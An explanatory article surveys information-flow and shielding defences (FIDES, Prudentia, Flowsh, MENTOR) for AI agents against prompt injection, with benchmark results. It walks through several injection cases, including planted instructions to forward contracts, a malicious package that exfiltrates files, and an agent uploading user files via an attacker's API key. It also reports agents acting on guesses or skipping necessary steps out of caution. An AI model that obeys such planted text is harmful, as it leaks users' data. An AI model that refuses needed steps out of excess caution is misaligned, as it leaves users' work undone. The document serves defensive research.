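Broad labels can also be wrong. GitHub's tool server has an optional setting that labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pasted a customer's email into a private bug report, the setting would also label any instructions in that email as trusted.

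### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025, mainly with GPT-4o as both the planning model and the quarantined model. They used AgentDojo's "Tool Knowledge" attack, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and plants instructions to call them. They compared FIDES with a basic planner, an ordinary agent loop that tracks labels but hides nothing.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding text in variables therefore stopped most of the attacks by itself, but the model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. No injections succeeded against a simpler planner that could never open variables, even without checks.

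Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic planner. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the benchmark, since the 152 successful attacks are only 24% of AgentDojo's original 629 pairings and an even smaller share of later versions.

The cost of the checks appears in the task completion rates, which they measured without any attack and averaged over five runs:

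| Planner and model | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, GPT-4o | off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, GPT-4o | on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Basic, o1 | off | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Basic, o1 | on | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
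| FIDES, o1 | off | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, o1 | on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The paper's main claim about usefulness is that, when both had policy checks, FIDES with GPT-4o completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the basic planner, averaged over the four suites. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the advantage was 16 points. But a developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with an agent without checks. FIDES averaged 34 points lower than such an agent with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

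Travel is the only suite where the basic planner with checks did better than FIDES. Many travel tasks use tools that may act on untrusted data as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks rarely blocked anything. FIDES lost tasks there because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. In other suites, GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In one Slack task, it listed all channels even though the user had already named the right one, which made the conversation untrusted.

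o1 used the variables more reliably. A better model can thus raise the completion rate without any change to the guarantee, because the same code still checks every call. Newer models don't automatically do better, however. In later runs by the same group, FIDES with o3-mini completed 50.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval.

Some failures were intended. Several banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and the policies block such actions because the file is untrusted.

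Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were in variables. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the description. The policy allowed the change because the agent had seen only trusted data, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

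### What the zero depends on

AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injection tasks targeted it. For example, if any attack used the body of an email, they treated all email bodies as untrusted. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo with injections only in predefined places, so the labels covered every place where an attack could occur.

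The result of zero shows that the tracking and checks work if the labels are right, but not how often developers would choose the right labels without knowing where attacks will appear. If they had missed one field, an injection there could have entered the conversation as trusted text, and the later checks would have relied on the wrong label.

The same choice affects the completion rates. Any field that no injection task targets stays trusted, even if an outsider could write to it in a real system. Labelling those fields as untrusted would probably block more legitimate tasks.

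The zero also covers only attacks that violated the policies, and some attackers still achieved their goals. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues excluded after manual review. Across all the planners, their review excluded three types of case. In the first, the benchmark had wrongly counted blocked calls as successes. In the second, the attacker got the intended result but the policy allowed it, such as a calendar event without participants or a Slack message to people who could already read its contents. In the third, the attack changed only the text of a reply, for instance by adding praise for a particular hotel.

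The tested policy was also weaker than the trusted-action policy in the paper's formal model. It checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted, but not the labels on the call's arguments. If a user asked the agent to pay a forged bill, the policy would allow the payment to the attacker's account.

Girrens and Wang (2026) describe this kind of attack in *SPA* and check the arguments as well. Their system fixes a complete plan before calling any tool, and with these checks, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against it. But the checks lowered its task completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need a value from an untrusted source.

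Many of the benchmark's attacks are also easy for this type of design to stop. Garby and colleagues examined the 144 pairings of user and injection tasks in the banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task would never involve, so a plan written in advance generally stops it without any labels. Only the other 47 test whether the labels add protection.

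Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs against Garby and colleagues' own agent, both on the same pairing of user task and attack. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The label correctly recorded that the request came from the file, but this did not establish whether the request was genuine. When Garby and colleagues removed the "endorse" command, the agent blocked this attack but could no longer make legitimate payments from a file.

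## Prudentia and Flowsh: fewer approvals and control of the command line

FIDES completed far fewer AgentDojo tasks with its policy checks on than an ordinary agent did without any. Such losses are the main practical objection to deterministic defences, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* puts them at up to 30% on this benchmark. In that paper, Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the comparison is unfair because an ordinary agent usually has to ask before it uses risky tools. In Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tool calls by itself but asks the user to approve all others. Published completion rates are implicitly based on a user approving every such request from an undefended agent and none from a defended one.

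### Counting approvals

To compare agents on equal terms, Kolluri and colleagues count v(τ), the number of tool calls in a run τ that need a person's permission. An agent with information-flow control needs permission only for calls that fail the policy check, while an ordinary agent needs it for every consequential action, because no code can show that any of them is safe.

HITL load, short for "human-in-the-loop load", is the total over all the tasks an agent completes:

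HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks i

TCR@k is the task completion rate when a person will step in at most k times per task. For n tasks:

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight: five without help, two with one approval each and one with four approvals. Its HITL load is 6, its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its TCR@4 is 80%. TCR@∞ sets no limit on approvals and is the completion rate that benchmarks normally report for undefended agents.

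HITL load excludes failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept repeating calls that the policy rejected, and the researchers assume that a person would have stopped it. Failing the hard tasks can therefore lower an agent's load, so the metric is informative only alongside the completion rate.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent, which has to ask before every consequential action, completed 62.5% of AgentDojo tasks with unlimited approvals but only 24.3% with none. FIDES completed 64.3% with unlimited approvals and 50.1% with none. Label checks reduced approvals even without hidden variables. Adding a plain tracker to the ordinary agent reduced its HITL load from 48.2 to 32.4 with no change in the tasks it completed.

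### Telling the model the rules

The model in FIDES does not know which policies the code enforces, so it may open variables it could have passed on unread. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the model this information. The system message explains labels and variables and tells the model to finish the task with as few interventions as possible. Each tool's description states whether it needs a trusted conversation. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool and write down why the quarantined model can't do the job, which calls will follow, and which of those calls will need permission.

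If the model ignores these instructions, it will ask for more approvals or fail more tasks, but the guarantee doesn't change.

Prudentia also lets the model ask the user for an approval or an endorsement. An approval permits one tool call. With an endorsement, the user declares that the contents of a variable are trustworthy, and the code changes the label from untrusted to trusted. The model can then read the data while the conversation stays trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a tool that the model can use without approval only in a trusted conversation. If the model reads the email without an endorsement, the user has to approve ten calls, whereas endorsing the email lets the agent carry out all ten without asking again.

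Under the system message, the model should request an endorsement if more than one such call will follow, and otherwise open the variable without one. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Neither required a consequential action, so the model opened the calendar entries and the email without requesting an endorsement and finished the task with no interventions. An injection in the email could still have led the model to show the user a link to a fake site, because the policies cover tool calls but not replies.

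Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secret data. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declare a document public but decided against it, because whether to share private information depends on the recipient and the occasion. The user therefore has to approve each call that would share secret data.

| Model | TCR@0, ordinary agent | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia | HITL load, ordinary agent | HITL load, FIDES | HITL load, Prudentia |
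|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline claims are that Prudentia completes up to 9 percentage points more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without human help (with o3-mini) and has up to 1.9 times lower HITL load (with o4-mini). The gains with GPT-5, reported only in the appendix, are much larger, at nearly 16 points and 5.7 times. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures. FIDES's load was low with that model partly because it failed more tasks. Even with unlimited help, it completed only 56.3%, compared with 61.4% for Prudentia. Still, Prudentia's long instructions seem to help only models that can follow them, which suggests that current models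 would benefit more than those in the table.

The instructions also make the agent more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, an average task in the office workspace cost 1.0 cents with the plain tracker, 1.7 cents with FIDES and 3.9 cents with Prudentia.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests browser agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. The researchers used variables to hide everything that site users had written, and treated the buttons and menus as trusted. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases, depending on the model. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. But the benchmark's only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and an agent can do both without reading any text from site users.

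### When the user endorses a malicious document

Suppose the email with ten jobs comes from an attacker and also contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward a contract to an outside address. If the user approves calls one at a time, the forwarding appears as an eleventh request showing the attacker's address. If the user instead endorses the email, the hidden line enters the conversation as trusted text, and any call it causes the model to make passes the trusted-action check.

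The endorsement also removes the protection of secrets. In these experiments, a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two basic policies, so the model can send a private document to anyone if the conversation is trusted. As long as the conversation keeps its trusted label, only the model's training prevents the attacker from getting the contract. The rule for choosing between endorsement and approval adds to the danger, because the model requests an endorsement when several consequential actions depend on the text, which is also when a mistake does the most damage.

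Kolluri and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They trust the user, and their claim that no attack succeeds assumes that the user reviews each request and stops the harmful ones. Ordinary code generates the request, so an attacker can't suppress it. But the attacker wrote the document that the user has to judge, and the paper leaves the design of the prompt to future work.

People do pass on malicious text in good faith. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run, as a colleague might, and the employee ran it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

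### How many attacks people catch

According to the same article, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they read plans more closely than individual commands.

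The later article gives stronger evidence from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because none of their own files were at risk. Even so, fewer prompts can't be the whole solution if people approve about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

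The information in an approval prompt also affects how many violations users approve. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested cases in which an action looks harmless by itself. For example, an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file that it built from raw invoice data, which the user had said must not leave the company. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them violations. They approved 55.0% of the violations when they saw a conventional prompt, 43.3% when the prompt included the exact arguments, and 32.5% when it included the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps.

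A fourth version presented the same facts as the log but added one sentence linking the relevant steps, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Half of the requests in the study were violations, and participants approved 24.2% of these with the fourth version. That was fewer than with the log, though the difference could be chance. The median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Information about where data came from therefore seems to reduce unsafe approvals, but it did not eliminate them.

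These findings also complicate the argument from HITL load. Since August 2026, Anthropic's classifier has been the default reviewer of tool calls for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. An agent with this kind of reviewer rarely needs a person, so its TCR@∞ is close to what users actually get. FIDES and Prudentia complete fewer tasks than such an agent, but they offer a guarantee that does not depend on recognising an attack. Anthropic concedes that its classifier does not eliminate risk.

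### Why nobody can judge a shell command in advance

Most tools in AgentDojo do one thing, such as sending an email, so a developer can write a policy for each. But coding agents do much of their work through the shell, a program that runs text commands. One command can start other programs, run a script it has just downloaded, and change any file the user can change.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "cargo build", a routine command for compiling software. If a project dependency is malicious, the command can read the user's private login key and alter the shell's configuration, but a permission prompt shows only "cargo build". The researchers analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. In 52 of them, a filter had judged the text of a command and missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks "rm",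 the usual command for deleting files, will not stop a short Python program that deletes the same files.

A static sandbox avoids the problem by limiting which files and internet addresses a command can reach, whatever the command does. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. But a static sandbox must either always allow a website or always block it, regardless of what the agent has already read. Fetching a page from a public website is harmless until the agent has read a secret, which it could then leak by including it in the web address it requests.

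Sandboxes can be too strict and too loose at once. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of poorly fitting sandboxes, which blocked test suites and builds but let agents delete project files inside the permitted area. Some products offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

Anthropic describes a leak through a sandbox that worked as designed. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API. A malicious file in the user's folder contained the attacker's instructions and API key. The agent used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account, and the sandbox allowed the upload because the API's address was approved.

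### How Flowsh runs a command

Flowsh, which Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, presented in November, extends the labels of FIDES to the shell. It does not try to predict what a command will do. It lets the command run and holds back the effects until ordinary code has checked them:

1. The agent's software passes on the command together with the conversation's label. Flowsh starts the command in a new sandbox, where it can reach the outside only through monitored files and a network proxy, a program that relays its traffic.
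2. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. Flowsh joins the labels of those files to the command's label.
3. Any changes to files go into a separate layer. The command can see its own changes, but the real files stay as they were.
4. The proxy holds each network request and compares the command's label at that moment with the destination. It forwards the request or refuses it.
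5. When the command ends, Flowsh checks the changed files against the final label. If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them all. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects them together, because applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.
6. Flowsh stores the final label with each changed file and attaches it to the output that goes back to the model.

The command's final label is the join of everything that may have influenced it:

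ℓ(command) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(servers contacted)

If the agent passes hidden variables to the command, their labels are included in the join too. Labels stay with the files, so they still apply in later sessions. Commands inside the sandbox cannot change the stored labels.

Network requests need an earlier check than file changes because nobody can undo a request once it is sent. Even a request that only fetches a page counts as sending data, since the server can record the address requested. After a refusal, the agent can ask the user to allow that destination for its next attempt, and the permission covers only one command.

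Flowsh is more restrictive when its information is incomplete. It treats opening a file as reading all of it. If records arrive too quickly, Flowsh pauses the command to catch up. If it still loses a record, it treats the command as if it could have read anything and applies the most restrictive label.

Staging file changes does not require labels. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user reviews them and lets the agent inspect and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 test tasks. Labels let Flowsh apply the safe changes without a review and control network requests, which no later review could undo.

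### The malicious package

In the main example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find related work on a topic and compare it with the user's project. The project's design document is confidential. One of the papers the agent downloads, acme.pdf, contains an instruction to install a software package called acme-compare and run it on the design document. The package belongs to the attacker and sends whatever it reads to the attacker's server.

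If the user has to approve each command, the request to install acme-compare comes after a series of similar, harmless requests, and the user may well accept it. A permissive sandbox runs everything, including the attack, while a strict one stops the attack but also blocks downloads that the task needs.

Flowsh labels acme.pdf untrusted and public because it came from the open web. Once the model has read its text, the conversation is untrusted too. The test policy lets an untrusted command write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, except for certain sensitive files there, such as scripts that run automatically. It lets a command contact a server if the command's label is trusted or if the server is allowed to read everything the command has read.

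If the agent has already opened the design document, the proxy refuses the request to download the package, because that request could carry confidential text. If the agent hasn't opened the document, the download succeeds, but the installation changes a folder outside the project, so Flowsh holds the changes and asks the user to approve them. If the user approves and the package then opens the document, the command's label becomes confidential, and the proxy refuses the connection to the attacker's server unless the user approves that too.

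The same policy would be much weaker against a malicious package that the user's request leads the agent to install. The tests label everything from package repositories as trusted. If the conversation and the project's files are also trusted, the command's label stays trusted, and the policy lets the package send those files to any server. A developer can remove the rule that lets trusted commands contact any server. Kim and colleagues suggest this to guard against the model's mistakes, but warn that it may require more approvals and reduce the number of tasks the agent completes alone.

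### Tests with a perfect approver and with none

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks they wrote themselves, called knowledge tasks, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also built 19 attack cases. In 11 of these, the attacker tries to overwrite a protected file that later runs as code, and in the other 8, the attacker tries to send out private data. Once the attacker's text reached the model, the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's entire output, so the attack results don't depend on the model's trained resistance.

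Flowsh was compared with three sandboxes and a plain tracker. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one combines two of Claude Code's configurations, and the strict one blocks all file changes and all network access except to package repositories. The plain tracker treats all shell output as untrusted and confidential.

In one setting, a perfect approver rejected every call that came from the attack and accepted all others. Any defence that could not guarantee a call's safety had to ask this approver. The other setting had no approver, so the sandboxes ran whatever their lists allowed, and Flowsh and the tracker blocked whatever failed their checks.

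| Defence | Knowledge tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Knowledge tasks completed, no approver | Terminal-Bench completed, no approver | Attack success rate, no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 | 94.1% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 | 76.5% | 64.8% | 7.7% |
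| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Plain tracker | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0% |

With the approver, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the lax sandbox on knowledge tasks, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. The lax sandbox required approval for every shell command, even one that only read a file. Many real products run read-only commands without approval, so their users would probably see a smaller reduction if they switched to Flowsh.

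When Flowsh ran without an approver, no attack succeeded in the 40 runs where the attacker's text reached a model. With the perfect approver, no attack succeeded against any of the five defences, but this result reflects the approver more than the defences. In 39 of 45 attacked runs in that setting, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the user would not have already approved a series of harmless requests. But a user who caught only 17% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, would still let most of these attacks through. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the information Flowsh can show about files and data flows helps people, or models acting as approvers, decide correctly.

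The objection about lost tasks still applies when there is no approver. Without one, Flowsh's completion rate on knowledge tasks was 35 points lower than the lax sandbox's. It finished all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data, such as answering questions from emails and then scheduling a meeting. Agents that handle a person's mail and calendar routinely do this kind of work. With approvals, Flowsh finished 21 of those 27 runs, at about 2.5 approvals each.

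Telling the model about labels can also make it too cautious. In all six knowledge-task runs that failed with the approver available, the model itself skipped a necessary step, such as following a link in a bug report labelled untrusted.

### Other limits of Flowsh

Flowsh gives each command a single label, so it can block a harmless action. If a command writes a file and only afterwards reads a secret, Flowsh still labels the file as secret. Tracking data inside each program would be more precise but require separate machinery for every programming language.

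Flowsh's sandbox shuts down every process when a command ends, so an agent can't start a server with one command and test it with the next. This caused 21 of Flowsh's 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench with the approver. Flowsh also doesn't support some network protocols. A shell command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

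Network labels are also coarse, because all data from one server gets the same label. Flowsh therefore cannot distinguish a company's private code on GitHub from a stranger's bug report there, or one account from another on the same server. If a developer listed Anthropic's programming interface as a permitted reader of the user's files, the upload to the attacker's account in the Cowork case would pass Flowsh's check too. Kim and colleagues propose using the access key in a request to determine what the request can read or change.

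The guarantee depends on the kernel monitor, the sandbox, the proxy and everything else on the user's computer. Programs outside the sandbox, for example, can alter the stored labels. As with FIDES, the guarantee also depends on correct labels. For the knowledge tasks, the researchers chose file labels to suit each task, for example by naming the research team as the permitted readers of a private project's documents. An ordinary user's folders have no such labels. Flowsh can treat unlabelled files as untrusted and private by default, which is safe but leads to more blocked requests and approvals.

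## Shields: from reinforcement learning to tool-using agents

FIDES and Flowsh check an action only when the agent attempts it. Suppose an agent must send a report to a client and can also read a confidential salary file. Both systems could let the agent read the file first and then block the report because it might contain salary data. A shield is a controller that lists the actions an agent may take in each state of the system. It excludes any action that would leave the agent without a sure way to follow the rules. In this example, it can prevent the problem by blocking access to the salary file until the agent has sent the report.

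Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some of the actions it tries may do damage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield between the learner and its environment to enforce a safety rule during and after learning.

### A safety rule and an abstract model

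Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step", F means "at some step, now or later", and X means "at the next step". A safety rule is one whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps, such as "the tank never overflows". "The agent eventually finishes" is not a safety rule, because an agent that hasn't finished yet might still do so.

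In their main example, a program learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Two parts of the rule are:

G(level < 100)

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The second formula means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that.

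The designer also supplies an abstract model, a simplified description of how the environment can react. Here it contains the limits on the flow but not the heating costs, which the learner has to discover. The model may include reactions that never happen in reality, but it must not omit any that do.

Software calculates from the rule and the model that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and the level will reach 100 if 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out.

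### Solving the game

To find such actions, the software turns the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment may react in any way the model allows, and the agent picks an action. The agent wins if it never breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win however the environment reacts.

An algorithm can find this region by working backwards. It starts with a list of the states that break the rule, then keeps adding states in which every available action could lead to a state already on the list, until there are none left to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every possible result lies inside it.

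For example, a cleaning robot might leave its dock with three units of charge. At each step outside the dock, it uses one unit to move one room further away, move one room back or wait. The rule is that its battery must never be empty outside the dock.

| Position | Charge | Actions the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 3 | Wait, move out |
| Room 1 | 2 | Wait, move back |
| Room 1 | 1 | Move back |
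| Room 2 | 1 | None are safe |

With two units left in room 1, the robot could move to room 2 without breaking the rule, since it would still have one unit. But any action in room 2 would use up that last unit outside the dock, since even moving back would only get the robot to room 1. The shield therefore has to block the move to room 2, one step before any violation could occur.

The environment is deterministic in this version. If a thick carpet could double the units any move uses, the shield would have to keep the robot in the dock, because moving out might use two units and the remaining one might not be enough to get back.

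### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the learner only the permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. This second type also works with an already trained program that was not designed for a shield. The learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then runs the first safe one.

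When a post-posed shield replaces a choice during training, the designer can either penalise the original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. The second option gives the learner no reason to stop making unsafe choices. Neither option guarantees that the learner will choose safely without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and robots in small grid worlds. The shielded learners broke no safety rules, did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster.

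### What the proof covers

The main result is that any learner behind the shield obeys the safety rule if the abstract model is correct. The run starts in the winning region. From every state in that region, at least one action keeps all possible next states inside it, and the shield permits only such actions. The run therefore never leaves the region, which contains no state that breaks the rule. This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses actions, so the guarantee holds even if the learner is badly trained or hostile.

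Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It bars an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, allowing that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

A wrong model can remove the protection entirely. If the shield's inputs show a reaction that the model rules out, the game counts as won for the agent and the shield permits every action from then on, because it only has to work in environments that fit the model. A real system would probably need a separate rule that stops the agent when this happens.

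### Risk thresholds and the Tempest tool

The original shields bar any action that has even a tiny chance of leading to a violation. In an environment with random failures, that may rule out almost every action. Many later shields instead permit an action if its risk is below a threshold.

Tempest is a tool for computing such shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, added a Python interface so that developers can attach a shield to standard training software with a few lines of code. For an action a in state s, Tempest computes

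risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

Here P is the probability of each next state, and r(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any behaviour can achieve from s′. The shield permits the action if the risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky actions. When the environment contains opponents, Tempest assumes they act as harmfully as possible.

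In one demonstration, an agent learned to cross slippery tiles next to lava. With the shield's threshold set to 1% or 0.1%, it rarely fell in, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk can add up over a run. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the total. If the run starts in a safe state, each permitted action has a risk of at most the threshold λ, and the shield never runs out of permitted actions, the probability of a violation within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a threshold of 1%, this bound is 63% after 100 steps. When no action is permitted, Tempest falls back to the least risky action, and the bound no longer holds.

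*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without ever interfering with a safe agent. Suppose a coin toss puts an agent in one of two rooms, each with a button that always causes an accident, and the total risk must not exceed 50%. An agent that would press the button in only one room stays within the limit, but an agent that would press it in both does not. The shield's input contains only the room that came up, so it cannot distinguish these agents. To enforce the limit, it has to block at least one of the buttons, which interferes with a safe agent that would have pressed only that one.

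Tempest still requires someone to write the model and a function that maps each observation to a model state. It also handles only small models, because it stores every state individually. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) builds shields for tool-using agents from logged data instead.

### MENTOR: a company manual as a game

An office agent handles emails and web pages, whose possible contents nobody can list as states. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, a paper from October, avoid this problem by modelling only the procedure that the agent has to follow. Their example is a manual for booking business trips, with three rules:

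- The agent must check the distance before making any booking.
- It may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- It may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

In temporal logic, the first rule becomes

¬(book_train ∨ book_flight) W check_distance

The operator W ("weak until") means the agent may not book until it has checked the distance, and can never book if it never checks. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

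Another formula uses F to require that the booking eventually succeed. Anand and colleagues call such a requirement an "open duty" until the agent has fulfilled it. A shield can enforce a duty here because every run ends with the tool call "done", which the shield can block while the duty is open.

Language models translate the manual into formulas once, before the agent starts work. One model writes the formulas, and another writes test runs that either follow or break the manual. Ordinary code checks the test runs against the formulas, and a third model settles disagreements. This process can find mistakes but cannot prove that the formulas match the manual. Neither could a proof checker such as Lean, because the manual is written in prose.

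Software then builds a game in which the agent picks a tool call and the environment picks its result. Each state records which requirements remain. MENTOR adapts a method from *Follow the STARs* (2025) to mark the calls in each state that are unsafe and those that make progress. For a single trip, the game looks roughly like this:

| State | Unsafe calls | Calls that make progress |
|---|---|---|
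| Distance not checked | Any booking, "done" | Check the distance |
| Distance under 500 km | Book a flight, "done" | Book a train |
| Distance of 500 km or more | "Done" | Book a train or a flight |
| Booking confirmed | Flights, if the distance is under 500 km | "Done" |

A deterministic evaluator, written in ordinary code, tracks the run through this game and checks every call before it executes. It also checks the call's arguments with a constraint solver, a program that can find values satisfying a set of conditions.

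Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent twice tries to book before checking the distance, and the evaluator blocks both calls. The agent then checks the distance, which is 700 km, and tries to book a business-class flight. The game permits a flight at this point, but the argument check blocks business class. The solver finds that economy would be acceptable, so the shield suggests that instead, with the rest of the booking unchanged.

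### Advice in the prompt or limits on the output

MENTOR can deliver the evaluator's decision to the agent in two ways. The prompt shield returns a message in place of the blocked call's result that quotes the rule and suggests a permitted call. If a permitted call leaves a duty unfulfilled, the shield adds a reminder to that call's result. The model can ignore this advice.

The token shield changes the model's next-token probabilities. It gives a probability of zero to tokens that could only lead to an unsafe tool name or complete a forbidden argument. It also raises the probability of tokens that continue a progressing call. A token of this kind with probability p gets a new weight of p + ηb, and the shield then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In the experiments, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent doesn't make the call. If the shield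 raises the weight of one token with a probability of 10% and changes no other weights before rescaling, that token's probability rises to 40% when b is 1 and 55% when b is 2.

In both cases, the evaluator checks the finished call and blocks it if it breaks a rule. The token shield still needs this check because it handles each argument separately, and two acceptable arguments can form a forbidden combination. The choice of shield therefore affects how often the agent finishes its task, but not which calls can run.

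In one test, a patient with low magnesium needed suitable food, and the manual required the agent to check the inventory first. Llama 3.1, a small open model, tried to give the patient milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked the call and suggested the inventory check, but the model tried other calls, repeated the blocked one and never treated the patient. With the token shield, the model could not generate the call for giving food until it had checked the inventory. It made the check, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

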